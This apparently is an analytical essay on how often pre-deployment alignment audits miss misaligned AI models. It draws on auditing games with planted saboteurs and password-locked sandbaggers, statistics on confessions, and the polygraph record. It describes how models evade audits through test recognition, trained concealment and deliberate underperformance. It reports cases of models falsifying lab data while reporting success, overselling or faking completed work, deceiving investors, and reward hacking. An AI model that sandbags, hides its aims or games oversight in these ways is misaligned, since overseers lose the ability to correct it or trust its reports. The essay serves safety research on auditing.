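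In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe the test closest to a real audit, which they ran at Anthropic. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of the company's internal systems. To produce the training examples, they told the model to sabotage Anthropic's work, let it plan in a private scratchpad, and recorded its answers. They then deleted the instructions and plans and trained on what was left. Two saboteurs were trained on examples meant to be subtle, and one of these was also trained on invented documents explaining why it had turned against the company. The third was trained on examples of doing as much damage as possible. The harmless models were the starting model and a version of it trained on documents about Claude's intended character.

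An auditing agent then tested all five models with the settings of a real pre-release audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts per audit from about 700 scenario descriptions. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the results. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

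The agent's own report and average scores exposed only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. In some transcripts, the other two clearly committed sabotage or stated outright that they intended to, and the agent nearly always flagged these transcripts correctly when it scored and summarised them one at a time. It lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report, because all five models also misbehaved in vaguer, more erratic ways.

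An average score can hide sabotage that appears in only a few transcripts. Suppose 20 of a saboteur's 2,100 transcripts contain blatant sabotage and score 9 out of 10 for misalignment, while the rest average 2. The saboteur's overall average is 2.07, so a harmless but slightly more erratic model that averages 2.1 would look worse. Bowman found the actual sabotage by sorting the transcripts and reading those with the highest scores, including scores for bizarre behaviour.

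Treutlein and colleagues point out that the saboteurs' averages would have stood out in a comparison with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less. But the two harmless models would have stood out too, so an auditor using that comparison would have caught every saboteur and raised two false alarms.

The result is encouraging, but it covers an easy case, as the word "overt" in the title indicates. Nobody trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors, and they sabotaged some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. Five models is also a very small sample. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and a method that wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would clear both about as often.

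Taylor and colleagues made the blue team's task much harder. Their game tested whether it could detect sandbagging, deliberate underperformance that could hide a dangerous ability from testers. The red team submitted two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. One sandbagger, Cedar, had learned to imitate a much weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The red team gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to make them look suspicious. The third was a small model with idle layers added to make it look bigger, so it seemed weak for its size.

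After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and wrongly concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its reasons for flagging Oak were only partly right. It was 75% sure that Oak was underperforming on the hacking exercises, which was true, but 92% sure that Oak was also underperforming on a set of reasoning tasks, where Oak was doing its best.

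In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. Showing Cedar a single correct answer to a test question restored much of its hidden ability, and the blue team correctly identified it as sandbagging. The team also stopped suspecting one of the harmless models, but it became unsure about Oak and ended with two of five correct. Training raised the scores of some harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues consider this kind of training more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A developer that only wants to measure a model's abilities reliably may not need to know whether the model was hiding them.

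| Study | What the auditors had to do | Misaligned models | Harmless models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Name the hidden objective | 1 | 0 | Not measured |
| *AuditBench* | Name the behaviour in up to ten guesses | 56 | 0 | Not measured |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Say which models were saboteurs | 3 | 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests | 2 | 3 | 3 of 3, then 2 of 3 |

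The two studies that measured false alarms therefore measured them on only five harmless models, not counting a practice round. The new tools have not filled this gap. Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapters often produce false alarms, because a model with none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on tends to claim some of them anyway. When they tried an adapter on Taylor's two sandbaggers, 33.0% of the answers mentioned something like sandbagging, against 15.8% of the answers from similar models that were not sandbagging. That difference is useful to an auditor who can compare both kinds of model, but an auditor with a single model would find its rate hard to interpret.

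*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind game in which auditors examined records of AI safety research instead of models. At a threshold where human auditors caught about half of the sabotaged projects, they also wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones.

### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

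These figures matter to a developer only if planted misalignment is a reasonable stand-in for misalignment that arises by accident. Planted flaws could be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, and there are good arguments for both.

Planting a flaw in a model leaves traces. Developers train real models on widely varied material, whereas the makers of a model organism add a short burst of training on one subject. AuditBench cites evidence that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, which may make its own models easier to audit. Its most successful tools seem to benefit from this, since they get the model to reproduce something like its training material. In the 2025 game, searching the training data was one of the keys to winning. But if a goal emerged gradually from millions of ordinary tasks, the data might contain no document describing it.

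Shenoy and colleagues tested something close to this with two AuditBench behaviours. When they trained the adapter before adding the behaviour to the model, the model reported the behaviour in 22% to 26% of its answers. When they trained the adapter on a model that already had the behaviour, the model reported it in only 8% to 10%. A naturally arising flaw is more like the second case, because a developer has no clean version of the finished model to start from. However, two behaviours are not much evidence, and the lower rates were still above the 0% they got without the adapter.

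Planted flaws can also be unusually visible in a model's written reasoning. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, a saboteur model refused to carry out an unauthorised deployment, as Anthropic would have wanted. But in its reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging the company and considered whether behaving well in a possible test would earn it more freedom later. The researchers suspect that a saboteur that had not learned its goal from explicit instructions or documents might not reveal it this way.

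Auditors in a game also know that it is a game, so they expect to find something and keep looking when the first results seem normal. Most people who audit a real model, by contrast, have seen many earlier models pass.

Planted misalignment can also be harder to catch than accidental misalignment, because a red team works to hide it from the auditors. Taylor's red team had Cedar copy a weaker model's probabilities for every possible next word, so that its mistakes would look genuine. It also trained the underperformance directly into both sandbagging models, so they did not have to reason about when to underperform, and the blue team could not catch them by reading their reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think this is probably too pessimistic about today's systems, because a model that had come to sandbag on its own might have to think the plan through in writing.

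AuditBench's training against confessing makes its models harder to audit in a similar way. Before that training, models that had learned from documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models that had learned from conversations to about 9%, according to the researchers' summary of *AuditBench*. After the stronger version of the training, the rates were about 2% and 1%. A developer might accidentally suppress confessions in a model whose misalignment arose naturally, for instance by penalising answers that make the model look bad, but would be unlikely to do so this thoroughly.

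Some planted flaws may also be hard to find because they rarely affect what the model does. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested seven AuditBench models built on a smaller Qwen model, chosen for how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour. The need to select models this way suggests that the behaviour is faint in some of the others. However, the AuditBench researchers confirmed that all 56 of their Llama models show their planted behaviours more than the original model does. Still, it is unclear whether failing to find a flaw that hardly ever shows should count as a miss.

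These arguments apply to different tools, so they do not cancel out. Tools that read a model's internals or search its training data probably do better on planted flaws than on natural ones. Questioning a model and reading its reasoning may well do worse, at least when the red team has trained the model not to reveal the flaw. A developer therefore cannot estimate the success rate on natural flaws by raising or lowering the rate from an auditing game by some standard amount.

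Kane and colleagues have come closest to testing the same method on both kinds of flaw. They briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. They first planted five behaviours, each appearing only when the model's instructions suggested that nobody was checking its answers. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish these models from harmless counterparts, but the new method distinguished all five pairs. It also distinguished the seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen.

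They then tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 writes as if it were in emotional distress after several rounds of conversation, and Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of its parameters free to change, Qwen3.6 reached 64% of the level of false claims it reached with all of them free. The figure was 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large-scale search had failed to find in Qwen3.6. Gemma likewise learned to express distress more easily than it learned two unrelated habits.

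So the method works on at least some natural flaws as well as on planted ones. But Kane and colleagues already knew about both natural behaviours, and an auditor has to know what to look for before making the training examples. They didn't measure miss or false-alarm rates. Neither behaviour involves a hidden goal, and a goal the model has reason to protect could be much harder to find.

Evidence about hidden or serious misalignment in real models is thinner and less reassuring. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage, but disagrees mainly about how well the alignment assessment could detect misalignment. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise the artificial scenarios as tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there could be more. Treutlein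 and colleagues say they did not design their saboteurs to exploit test recognition, so their result does not answer METR's objection. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release audits found no sign of the misalignment behind the cybersecurity incidents of 2026.

### What a confessed model would add

A confirmed confession would give researchers a misaligned model that nobody had designed to be found or to avoid being found. They could then check the planted cases against it.

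The developer could start by having fresh auditing agents examine the confessed model many times, as AuditBench did with its models. The agents would need to be unaware of the confession, so they could not have access to the news or run on models trained after the story broke. If an earlier checkpoint from the same training run lacks the trait, it may be a better harmless comparison than the decoys in any of the games. The two models would be alike in most other ways, so the agents would have to find the misalignment itself instead of some side effect of how it got there.

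The developer could also build a planted twin by training the harmless checkpoint to have the trait the model confessed to. Suppose agents using a particular tool identify the trait in 14 of 16 runs on the twin and in 3 of 16 on the confessed model. If both models show the trait about equally often, that gap would be good evidence that the tool's results on planted flaws of this kind are too optimistic. If the tool does about equally well on both, its results on other model organisms become somewhat more believable.

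The twin matters because the confessed model is a biased sample of natural misalignment. It counts as a miss only because it passed an audit, so that audit's methods will probably do badly on it even if natural flaws are on average no harder to find than planted ones. Comparing it with the average model organism would therefore exaggerate the difference between natural and planted flaws. Comparing it with its twin reduces this bias but does not remove it, since the twin has not had to pass the same audit. The comparison should also include natural flaws that the developer's audits caught, such as the password guessing that reviewers noticed while Mythos 5.1 was still in training.

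## What one missed model says about the miss rate

A confirmed confession gives a developer one misaligned model that its audit cleared. That isn't enough to work out a miss rate, which depends on how many misaligned models the audit has examined and how many it caught. The simplest case assumes the confessed model is a random pick from all the misaligned models the developer has audited. That assumption usually fails, but even if it held, one miss would reveal little about the rate.

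### What a few misses can rule out

Suppose an audit catches 97% of misaligned models. A misaligned model would then pass only 3% of the time, so it would be quite unlikely for a developer's first known misaligned model to have passed. By convention, statisticians reject a hypothesis if results at least as extreme as the observed ones would occur less than 5% of the time under it. After one miss in one trial, they would therefore reject every sensitivity (the share of misaligned models an audit catches) above 95% and no others. An audit that catches 90% of misaligned models would still miss the first one 10% of the time, which isn't rare enough to reject that sensitivity.

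A longer run of misses lets us reject lower sensitivities. If *s* is the sensitivity and the trials are independent, the chance of missing *n* misaligned models in a row is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Three straight misses reject sensitivities above 63% at the 5% level, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 5%. Ten reject those above 26%. It takes five to reject the hypothesis that an audit catches half of all misaligned models.

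An outsider who knows only about one confession can therefore conclude little more than that the audit isn't nearly perfect. The probability that the sensitivity is below the limit depends on what people had reason to believe before the confession. This method leaves that out, so the 5% rule doesn't mean that the probability is 95%.

### Adding the planted cases

Developers usually have some evidence of an audit's sensitivity already, because they have tried it on models with planted flaws. A standard way to combine that evidence with a new miss is to count all the catches and misses, then add one imaginary catch and one imaginary miss. The estimated sensitivity is the number of real catches plus one, divided by the number of real cases plus two.

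The fraction is the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each sensitivity from 0% to 100% is. Before any real cases are counted, the two imaginary cases make the curve flat, so every sensitivity is equally plausible and the average is 50%. Each catch shifts the curve towards 100%, each miss shifts it towards 0%, and the curve narrows as cases accumulate.

In the auditing game that Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic, a person working with an auditing agent caught all three saboteurs, while the agent's own report and scores exposed only one. The estimated catch rate is 4/5 (80%) from the first record and 2/5 (40%) from the second. The table shows how each estimate changes if real misaligned models then pass the audit. The last row is a made-up audit with a much longer record.

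| Record on planted flaws | Estimate at the start | After one miss | After three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 caught out of 3 | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 1 caught out of 3 | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| 30 caught out of 30 | 97% | 94% | 89% |

One miss lowers the first audit's estimated catch rate by 13 percentage points, from 80% to 67%, and the second's by about 7, from 40% to 33%. Each estimate started with five cases, including the imaginary ones. The miss adds a sixth case to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so both estimates shrink by a sixth. A developer learns little from one miss if it expected its audit to miss three models in five. It has more to revise if it expected one miss in five, because its estimated miss rate rises from 20% to 33%.

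One miss lowers trust in an audit less when the audit has a long record. The audit with 30 catches loses only three points, because one miss is a small part of 33 cases. So a miss matters most for an audit that people rated highly on little evidence, as in the first row.

These estimates are also much less precise than a single percentage makes them look. After three catches and one miss, the Beta distribution gives a 90% probability that the sensitivity is between 34% and 92%.

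The estimates also give a planted saboteur the same weight as a naturally misaligned model. Someone who doubts the two are comparable can count each planted case as a fraction of a natural one. If three planted saboteurs count as one natural case, the first audit's estimated catch rate starts at 67% and falls to 50% after one miss.

A developer may also be unsure that its audit missed something. If it is only 66% sure, as in the earlier example of four premises, it should move its estimate about two-thirds as far as it would for a certain miss, from 80% to about 71%.

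### The catches that nobody hears about

Everything so far assumes that the developer would have found out about the confessed model's misalignment whatever the audit's result. In practice, a developer that catches a misaligned model will probably retrain or shelve it, so the model never confesses in public.

A single public confession can be equally likely under very different miss rates. Suppose one company trains 20 misaligned models, and its audit catches 16 and misses 4. Another company trains 4, and its audit misses all of them. Both companies release the models their audits missed, and each released model independently has a one-in-four chance of confessing later. The chance of exactly one confession is then 42% for both companies, so a single confession gives an outsider no reason to favour a miss rate of 20% over one of 100%.

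To calculate a rate, the outsider also needs the total number of misaligned models that went through the audit. The companies know only part of that total. The first company would estimate 17/19, or 89%, from its record of 16 flagged models and one confession. That is too high, because three misaligned models passed and stayed silent. If some of the 16 flags had been false alarms, the estimate would be further off.

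The inference is easier for the second company. If its audits have never flagged a model, they have caught no natural misalignment and missed at least one case. The only remaining reason to think the audits work would be a good record of finding planted flaws. Even if auditors found and fixed many small faults during training, that would change little unless the faults were of the same kind as the one the model confessed to.

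Paying models to confess, as Redwood Research has proposed, could distort the count further. If a developer offers deals only to models that passed their audits, every confession it receives will count as a miss. Suppose an audit catches 90 of 100 misaligned models and the other 10 all take the deal. Anyone who counted only the confessions would see ten misses in ten trials and reject any sensitivity above 26%, even though the audit's true sensitivity was 90%.

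A developer could avoid this by making the same offer to every checkpoint before the audit and withholding the answers from the auditors until they had reported. The models that confessed would then include some that the audit later caught. If the offer came after the audit, models that knew they had been caught would have less to lose by confessing, so they would be overrepresented among the confessions.

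### Auditing until the model passes

A developer whose model fails an audit can retrain it and audit it again, which can make the chance that a misaligned model eventually passes much higher than the miss rate of a single audit. Suppose that each audit has an 80% chance of catching the misalignment, that the results are independent, and that the misalignment survives every round of retraining. The model has a 20% chance of passing the first audit. Its chance of failing five in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. Within ten, the chance is 89%.

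If such a model passed on its fifth attempt and later confessed, the count for that model alone should be four catches and one miss, which gives an estimated catch rate of 5/7, or 71%. An outsider who saw only the released model would count one miss and no catches, which gives 33%. Both numbers can be useful, because the first estimates how good the audit is and the second bears on how good the whole release procedure is.

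The 67% depends heavily on the assumptions:

- If the audit flags the same model every time because it uses the same scenarios, repeating it adds nothing, and the chance of a pass stays at 20%.
- If each retraining has a 50% chance of removing the misalignment, the chance that a model passes within five attempts while still misaligned falls to 33%.
- If retraining teaches the model to pass, so that the audit's chance of catching it drops from 80% to 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% over the five attempts, the chance of a pass rises to 93%.

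How the developer responds to a failure therefore matters as much as how often it repeats the audit. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives the example of a developer whose training ideas produce misaligned models 90% of the time. Its test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and trains a new one from another idea, the model that eventually passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, because in a batch of 100 new models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass.

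If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, the post argues that the chance that a model that passes is aligned is probably about 10%, the same as with no test, because the penalty would turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. The post presents this as a judgement about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows mathematically from the assumptions. If the developer repeatedly patches one model without curing it, the figure falls between the two. With the same numbers and up to ten attempts, about 15% of the models that passed would be aligned.

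A commenter objected that training ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, since many will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. The reply was that testing helps whenever some ideas work and others don't. That seems right, but in the hard case a developer that keeps discarding models will still end up with a misaligned one, since one in ten misaligned models passes the test. A long run of failures before a pass is therefore a warning about the model that passed, but the final result doesn't show those failures.

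AI agents make it easy to try many fixes. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to fix ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods, scored the results on public benchmarks, and built on whatever scored best. In the main experiments, the researchers did not use Petri, the open-source auditing agent, to choose between methods, so it remained a fair test. The trained models did better on it than the originals for almost every failure.

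In other runs, however, the agents trained directly against Petri's scores. Twelve agents worked for a week on each of two larger models, trying to improve ten safety scores at once. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper version of the work, mentions a similar run on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. It warns that a model that recognises an audit might behave well only during the audit, in which case the score would measure test recognition instead of safety. A developer that trains against an audit needs a separate one that was not used in training to estimate how many misaligned models still pass.

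Choosing the best of many attempts also inflates the result, even when nobody is training against the audit. Chen and colleagues note that their best score is partly luck because it is the highest of about 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points above its true level.

### Many tests of one model

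Treutlein and colleagues' audits produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, but these may not be independent chances to catch a saboteur. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test could behave well in all 2,100 for the same reason. If each transcript independently had a 1% chance of exposing a saboteur, the chance that none would do so is less than one in a billion, so a developer that later learned the model was a saboteur would have little reason to attribute the miss to that kind of luck.

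Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, usually written ρ, between two results from the same model. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if the second always repeats the first. For estimating how an audit performs across models, *n* results from one model count as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent results. If ρ is 1, the 2,100 transcripts count as one result. If ρ is 0.1, they count as about ten, and adding more transcripts from the same model can't raise the figure above ten.

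The same goes for repeated audits of a confessed model. Suppose fresh auditing agents find its misalignment in 3 of 16 runs. Those runs are good evidence that this model is hard to catch, but they cover only one model. If the developer's record was three catches out of three, counting every run separately would add 3 catches and 13 misses and cut the estimated catch rate from 80% to 33%. Counting the model once, as 3/16 of a catch and 13/16 of a miss, would cut it only to 70%.

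Successive models may not be fully independent either. If three releases were trained on much the same data and all confessed to the same goal, the developer would have something closer to one independent miss than three.

### Spies who passed the polygraph

Intelligence agencies have tried to estimate a similar miss rate for the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for the Soviet Union in 1985, passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and April 1991, according to the CIA's Inspector General. A background investigation had raised questions about his spending before the 1991 examination, but nobody gave the examiners the findings.

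In a 1991 polygraph, Ames at first reacted to a question about concealed contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped the test and called it incomplete, and a different examiner passed him four days later. Investigators focused on Ames after matching his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official, and in 1993 they found a note to the Russians in his household rubbish. He pleaded guilty in 1994.

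Salon (1999) reported that Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who spied for China, had also passed a polygraph, and that scores of the CIA's Cuban agents who were really working for Fidel Castro had fooled US examiners for years. But a list of spies who passed has the same gap as a list of models that confessed after a clean audit, because it is much less likely to include spies whom the polygraph exposed early or deterred from applying.

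The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a polygraph that is assumed to be more accurate than the evidence supports. If examiners set the threshold to catch most spies, 8 of the 10 fail, but so do 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it to limit false alarms, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the spies pass.

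If ten spies take a polygraph and their results are independent, at least one will pass 89% of the time when the test's sensitivity is 80%, and almost always when it is 20%. The Ames case proves that the polygraph can miss a spy, but it barely helps us choose between those two rates, because at least one spy passing is nearly as likely at 80% as at 20%.

Confessions have also made the polygraph look better than it is. Researchers who study real criminal cases often count a suspect as guilty only if someone confesses. Guilty suspects who pass the polygraph are less likely to confess, as are models that hide their goals well enough to pass an audit. In an example from the National Research Council, 30% of the guilty suspects who fail confess, compared with 10% of those who pass. A study of the confessed cases would then put the polygraph's sensitivity at 86% when it is really 67%. Deals offered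 only to models that passed would create the opposite bias and make the audit look worse.

Such a bias is plausible but not inevitable. *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimate?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2003) used cases from a large US government polygraph programme to compare guilty suspects who had confessed with guilty suspects caught by other means. It found no difference in how well the polygraph had detected the two groups. This is evidence against assuming a large bias, although a failed polygraph may have led investigators to some of the suspects who never confessed. Developers could make the same comparison between misaligned models that confessed and those caught in other ways, once there are enough of both.

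Laboratory studies did not settle the polygraph's miss rate either. The National Research Council found that when examiners wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, they caught between 43% and 100% of liars, depending on the study. Most of the studies used mock crimes, often with student suspects. The council thought accuracy in the field was probably lower, partly because medical tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations. It found only one study of an actual screening programme that could be checked against outcomes, and that study was flawed.

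The committee concluded that polygraph screening was not accurate enough for the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to rely on. In October 2006 the department stopped giving employees polygraph tests unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

AI developers are better placed than the CIA was to estimate a miss rate, because they can save the exact model that passed, audit it again, and create as many deliberately misaligned test models as they want. But if they publish only their final clean results and the occasional scandal, outsiders will be no better able to estimate the rate than they were with the polygraph. The committee noted that the annual reports US polygraph programmes sent to Congress provided no basis for assessing accuracy.

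### Records that would make the rate estimable

The National Research Council suggested several kinds of field research, including logs of when people made admissions and whether an examiner had just accused them of lying. It also suggested slipping trained actors into real screening, and having examiners score the charts of known spies without knowing whose they were. For alignment audits, a developer would need to publish:

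1. every audit it ran, with the date, the checkpoint and the result, including audits of checkpoints that it never released;
2. what it did after each failure, how many attempts it made, and whether it used the audit's scores to train the model or choose between versions;
3. which models it asked to confess or offered deals, whether it did so before or after the audit, and how many denied being misaligned;
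4. how its auditors did on misaligned and harmless models that it slipped into their normal work without telling them;
5. the results of a much deeper investigation of some models that passed, chosen at random.

The fifth item does the most to recover the missing denominator. Suppose a developer audits 40 separately trained models, flags 12 and clears 28. It investigates all 12 flagged models and finds 8 misaligned. It also investigates 7 of the 28 cleared models, chosen at random, and finds 1 misaligned. Among the models investigated, the audit caught 8 of the 9 misaligned ones, or 89%. But the developer investigated only a quarter of the cleared models, so finding one misaligned model there suggests about four among all 28. That makes about 12 misaligned models in total, of which the audit caught 8, or about 67%. Medical researchers make the same correction when they can verify a diagnosis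 for only some of the patients who tested negative.

At 95% confidence, finding one misaligned model in a sample of seven is compatible with 1 to 14 misaligned models among the 28, so the audit's real catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 89%. The deeper investigation could miss misalignment too, in which case the real rate could be below 36%.

Someone other than the developer should probably keep the records. The National Research Council worried that the agencies funding polygraph research also depended on the test, and recommended that an organisation with no operational stake in the polygraph run a substantial part of the research. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, because a high miss rate would undermine their case for releasing their models.

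With such records, a confession could improve the estimate a little. Suppose one of the 21 cleared models that the developer had not investigated confesses, and other evidence confirms it. There would then be at least two misses instead of one, so the highest possible catch rate would fall from 89% to 80%. Adding the confessed model to the estimated four misses would count it twice, because that estimate already covers all 28 cleared models.

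## Why an audit misses, and how to find out which reason applied

Even a precise miss rate would not tell a developer what to repair. Suppose a model confesses that it writes weaker code for AI safety projects when it expects nobody to check the work closely, and other evidence confirms this. The audit could have missed the habit for five reasons:

1. Untested situation: the audit never gave the model a safety project to work on.
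2. Rare behaviour: the audit included forty safety projects, but the model weakens its code in about one project in a hundred.
3. Test recognition: the model took the simulated company for a test and did its best work.
4. Lost evidence: the model weakened the code in six transcripts, but the judge model scored them as ordinary bugs and nobody read them.
5. Accepted evidence: reviewers read the six transcripts, discussed them, and decided that the model had been careless.

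Evidence that was lost or accepted is still in the developer's files. If the audit didn't test the situation, the behaviour was rare, or the model recognised the test, the files contain no misbehaviour, though the model may have written in its chain of thought that the scenario looked artificial.

### Several reasons at once

One miss can have several of these causes. Suppose the audit produces 2,100 transcripts, and 105 of them involve a safety project. The model recognises the test in 40% of the 105 and doesn't weaken its code there. It weakens its code in 5% of the other 63, or about three. Reviewers notice one in three of these transcripts and treat half of what they notice as serious. The audit then has a 59% chance of producing no serious finding.

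If the model never recognised a test, that chance would fall to 42%. If the audit had twice as many safety projects, it would fall to 35%, and if reviewers noticed every weakened piece of code, to 20%. None of these is *the* reason for the miss. The developer can still ask how much each repair would have helped, and here better reading would have helped most. (The calculation treats the transcripts as independent, which flatters the audit.)

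### Where concealment fits

A model may deliberately hide its aims, and this motive can cause an audit to miss them for any of the five reasons. Souly and colleagues, who found no sabotage in their tests, warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, or when some other trigger occurs. An audit that never supplies the trigger leaves that situation untested. A model that hides its aims may also behave well because it recognises a test, or describe its bad work so innocently that reviewers overlook or excuse it.

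In one example of that last kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced an experiment's data with zeros in a simulated laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes the model's reasoning that if it cancelled the job, colleagues would restart it, so it had to "intervene subtly". The model then reported a routine success.

All five reasons can apply even when a model isn't concealing anything. A model may behave well in chat-style tests only because its safety training consisted of chats, so knowing why the audit missed doesn't settle whether the model was hiding something. A better sign of motive is whether the model's behaviour follows its incentives. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) tested this on checkpoints of o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In one version of a question-answering test, the model learned that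 a high score would block its deployment, and in the other that a low score would. During training, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly only in the version that gave it a reason to underperform.

### Situations nobody tested

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, describes models that learned during training to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. The models became misaligned in other ways too. After safety training on chat-style prompts, they behaved well in chat-style tests, so an audit made up of conversations would have cleared them. They were still misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out work.

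Current audits include agentic tasks, but mostly not the kind described in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The piece describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for very difficult work, often in long autonomous runs whose results were hard to check with a program. The models oversold their work, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and on the hardest tasks quite often cheated without making that clear. The piece concludes that they are much more misaligned than Anthropic's system cards suggest.

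This is one person's experience, and the author says the tasks were unusual. The author suspects that unusual tasks are only part of the explanation, and that Anthropic has overfitted to its own measurements and its staff's use of the models. Commercial incentives to understate problems might explain whatever remains, and that part would be a case of accepted evidence.

Auditors tend to build scenarios around faults they already know. Souly and colleagues based their safety-research scenarios on behaviour they had seen in Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5, such as overstepping authority. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it gives unfamiliar faults less chance to appear. Lynch and colleagues developed the laboratory scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate of the behaviour in another model may only mean they had not found the version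 of the scenario that would elicit it.

### Behaviour that did not appear

Lynch and colleagues ran the laboratory scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did so in one. The other ten never did. If a model's true rate is 5%, 20 runs will miss the interference 36% of the time, and 20 clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 14%. Lynch and colleagues consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but not enough to rank models.

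A single run can be misleading in either direction. In another of their scenarios, a startup founder wants help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the investors misleading notices and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In a second, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors, against the founder's instructions.

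Audits of the current size will probably miss much rarer behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed by hand that in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations, the model reasoned about how someone might be grading or monitoring it. An auditor would need about 30,000 comparable conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that rate. With 4,100 sessions, the number Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1, the chance would be 34%.

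Misbehavior can also seem rare because nobody has found its trigger. A model that misbehaves in one task out of 200 might do so at random, or it might do so every time in the 0.5% of tasks that share some feature. In the second case, the developer needs different scenarios, because running more of the old ones would be a slow way to find the trigger.

### Models that recognise the test

The evidence that models recognise tests is strong. Souly and colleagues measured how often models mentioned, without prompting, that someone might be testing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before acting, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Without reasoning, the rates were 26.5% and 12.7%.

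They also separated two reasons a model might suspect a test. The environment can look fake, for instance because a simulated tool returns implausible results, or the task itself can look like a test, because few people ask a model for help with work that offers a good opportunity for sabotage. To measure the effect of the environment alone, they took records of their own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarised the tasks, and reran them in a simulation built to resemble Claude Code. When they asked models which of two records came from a test, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance.

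The same simulation did much less to disguise sabotage scenarios, which all the models still rated as more test-like than real use. Souly and colleagues think this suspicion may be unavoidable, but that it would not invalidate a test if the same task made a model equally suspicious in real use, since the model would then behave the same way in both.

Models' recognition of tests has grown quickly. In the alignment tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya used, the share of o3's answers that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training meant only to improve its abilities. In more recent OpenAI training runs, models also reasoned more about grading and oversight as training went on. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.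 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

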